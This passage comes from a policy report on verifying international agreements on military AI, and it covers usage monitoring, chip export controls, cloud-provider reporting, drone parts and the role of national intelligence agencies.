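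Inspectors could instead monitor how an army uses a model, but this is generally harder than monitoring training because it exposes more secrets and because the same request can be harmless or forbidden depending on its purpose. For example, a relief agency might ask a model to find occupied buildings in satellite images after an earthquake, and an army might make the same request to draw up a list of targets.

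A government could more easily prove a limited claim about a system it had declared, such as that its targeting software ran only a model that had passed agreed tests. The data centre would store a hash of every request and answer, and inspectors would choose a random sample to examine at a neutral site. This would give outsiders some evidence about software they now have to take on trust, though it would not prove that the army had no other targeting software.

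Nobody is negotiating such a rule. The Geneva mandate covers only autonomous weapons, whose models can be too small for this kind of monitoring to detect. Monitoring might work for decision-support systems, but the mandate does not cover them.

### Export controls and reports from suppliers

Governments can monitor the supply of advanced chips because very few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

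Export controls can make chips harder to get, but they do not show what happens to a chip after it is sold. Ansari points out that they cannot detect a buyer who sends chips on through a third country, or a banned customer who rents computing power online. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes detecting some of these cases through live video tours, in which an auditor directs staff around the data centre, and through audits of the capacity that cloud companies sell to each customer. A tour could confirm that the chips were where the buyer said they were, but not what they were computing. Governments could test both methods on exports before relying on them in a treaty.

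Suppliers' reports have had little independent checking. A 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report computing clusters that had fast enough networks and a top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, about that of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it showed that such reporting is practical, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if companies had reasons to cheat. The EU also relies on developers' own figures.

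Cloud companies could provide better evidence from data they already collect. In one set of experiments, software used measurements such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. Researchers have not systematically tested how well this works when customers disguise their work. Even software that recognised training perfectly would not reveal its purpose, because training a model to find tumours in scans can produce much the same measurements as training one to find tanks in photographs.

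Controls on drone parts are harder to enforce, because many of the parts are cheap and have ordinary civilian uses. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and similar devices. The discovery showed that the controls had failed to keep the part out of a Russian weapon, but it also gave investigators a part to trace back through distributors. Monitoring limited to data-centre chips would not have covered the Jetson.

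### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies have the best record of finding what governments want to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from their own work. Much of the public evidence on autonomous weapons has also come from intelligence services and captured equipment. Ukraine, for example, learned about Russia's V2U drone by examining those sent against it.

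But this evidence is hard to use in a treaty. An agency may be unable to publish its findings without exposing an informant, and it can also be wrong, as American agencies were about Iraq's weapons in 2002. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that smaller states could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has strong reason to expose the other. Smaller states would have less protection if both powers preferred to keep quiet, for instance because both were breaking the same rule.
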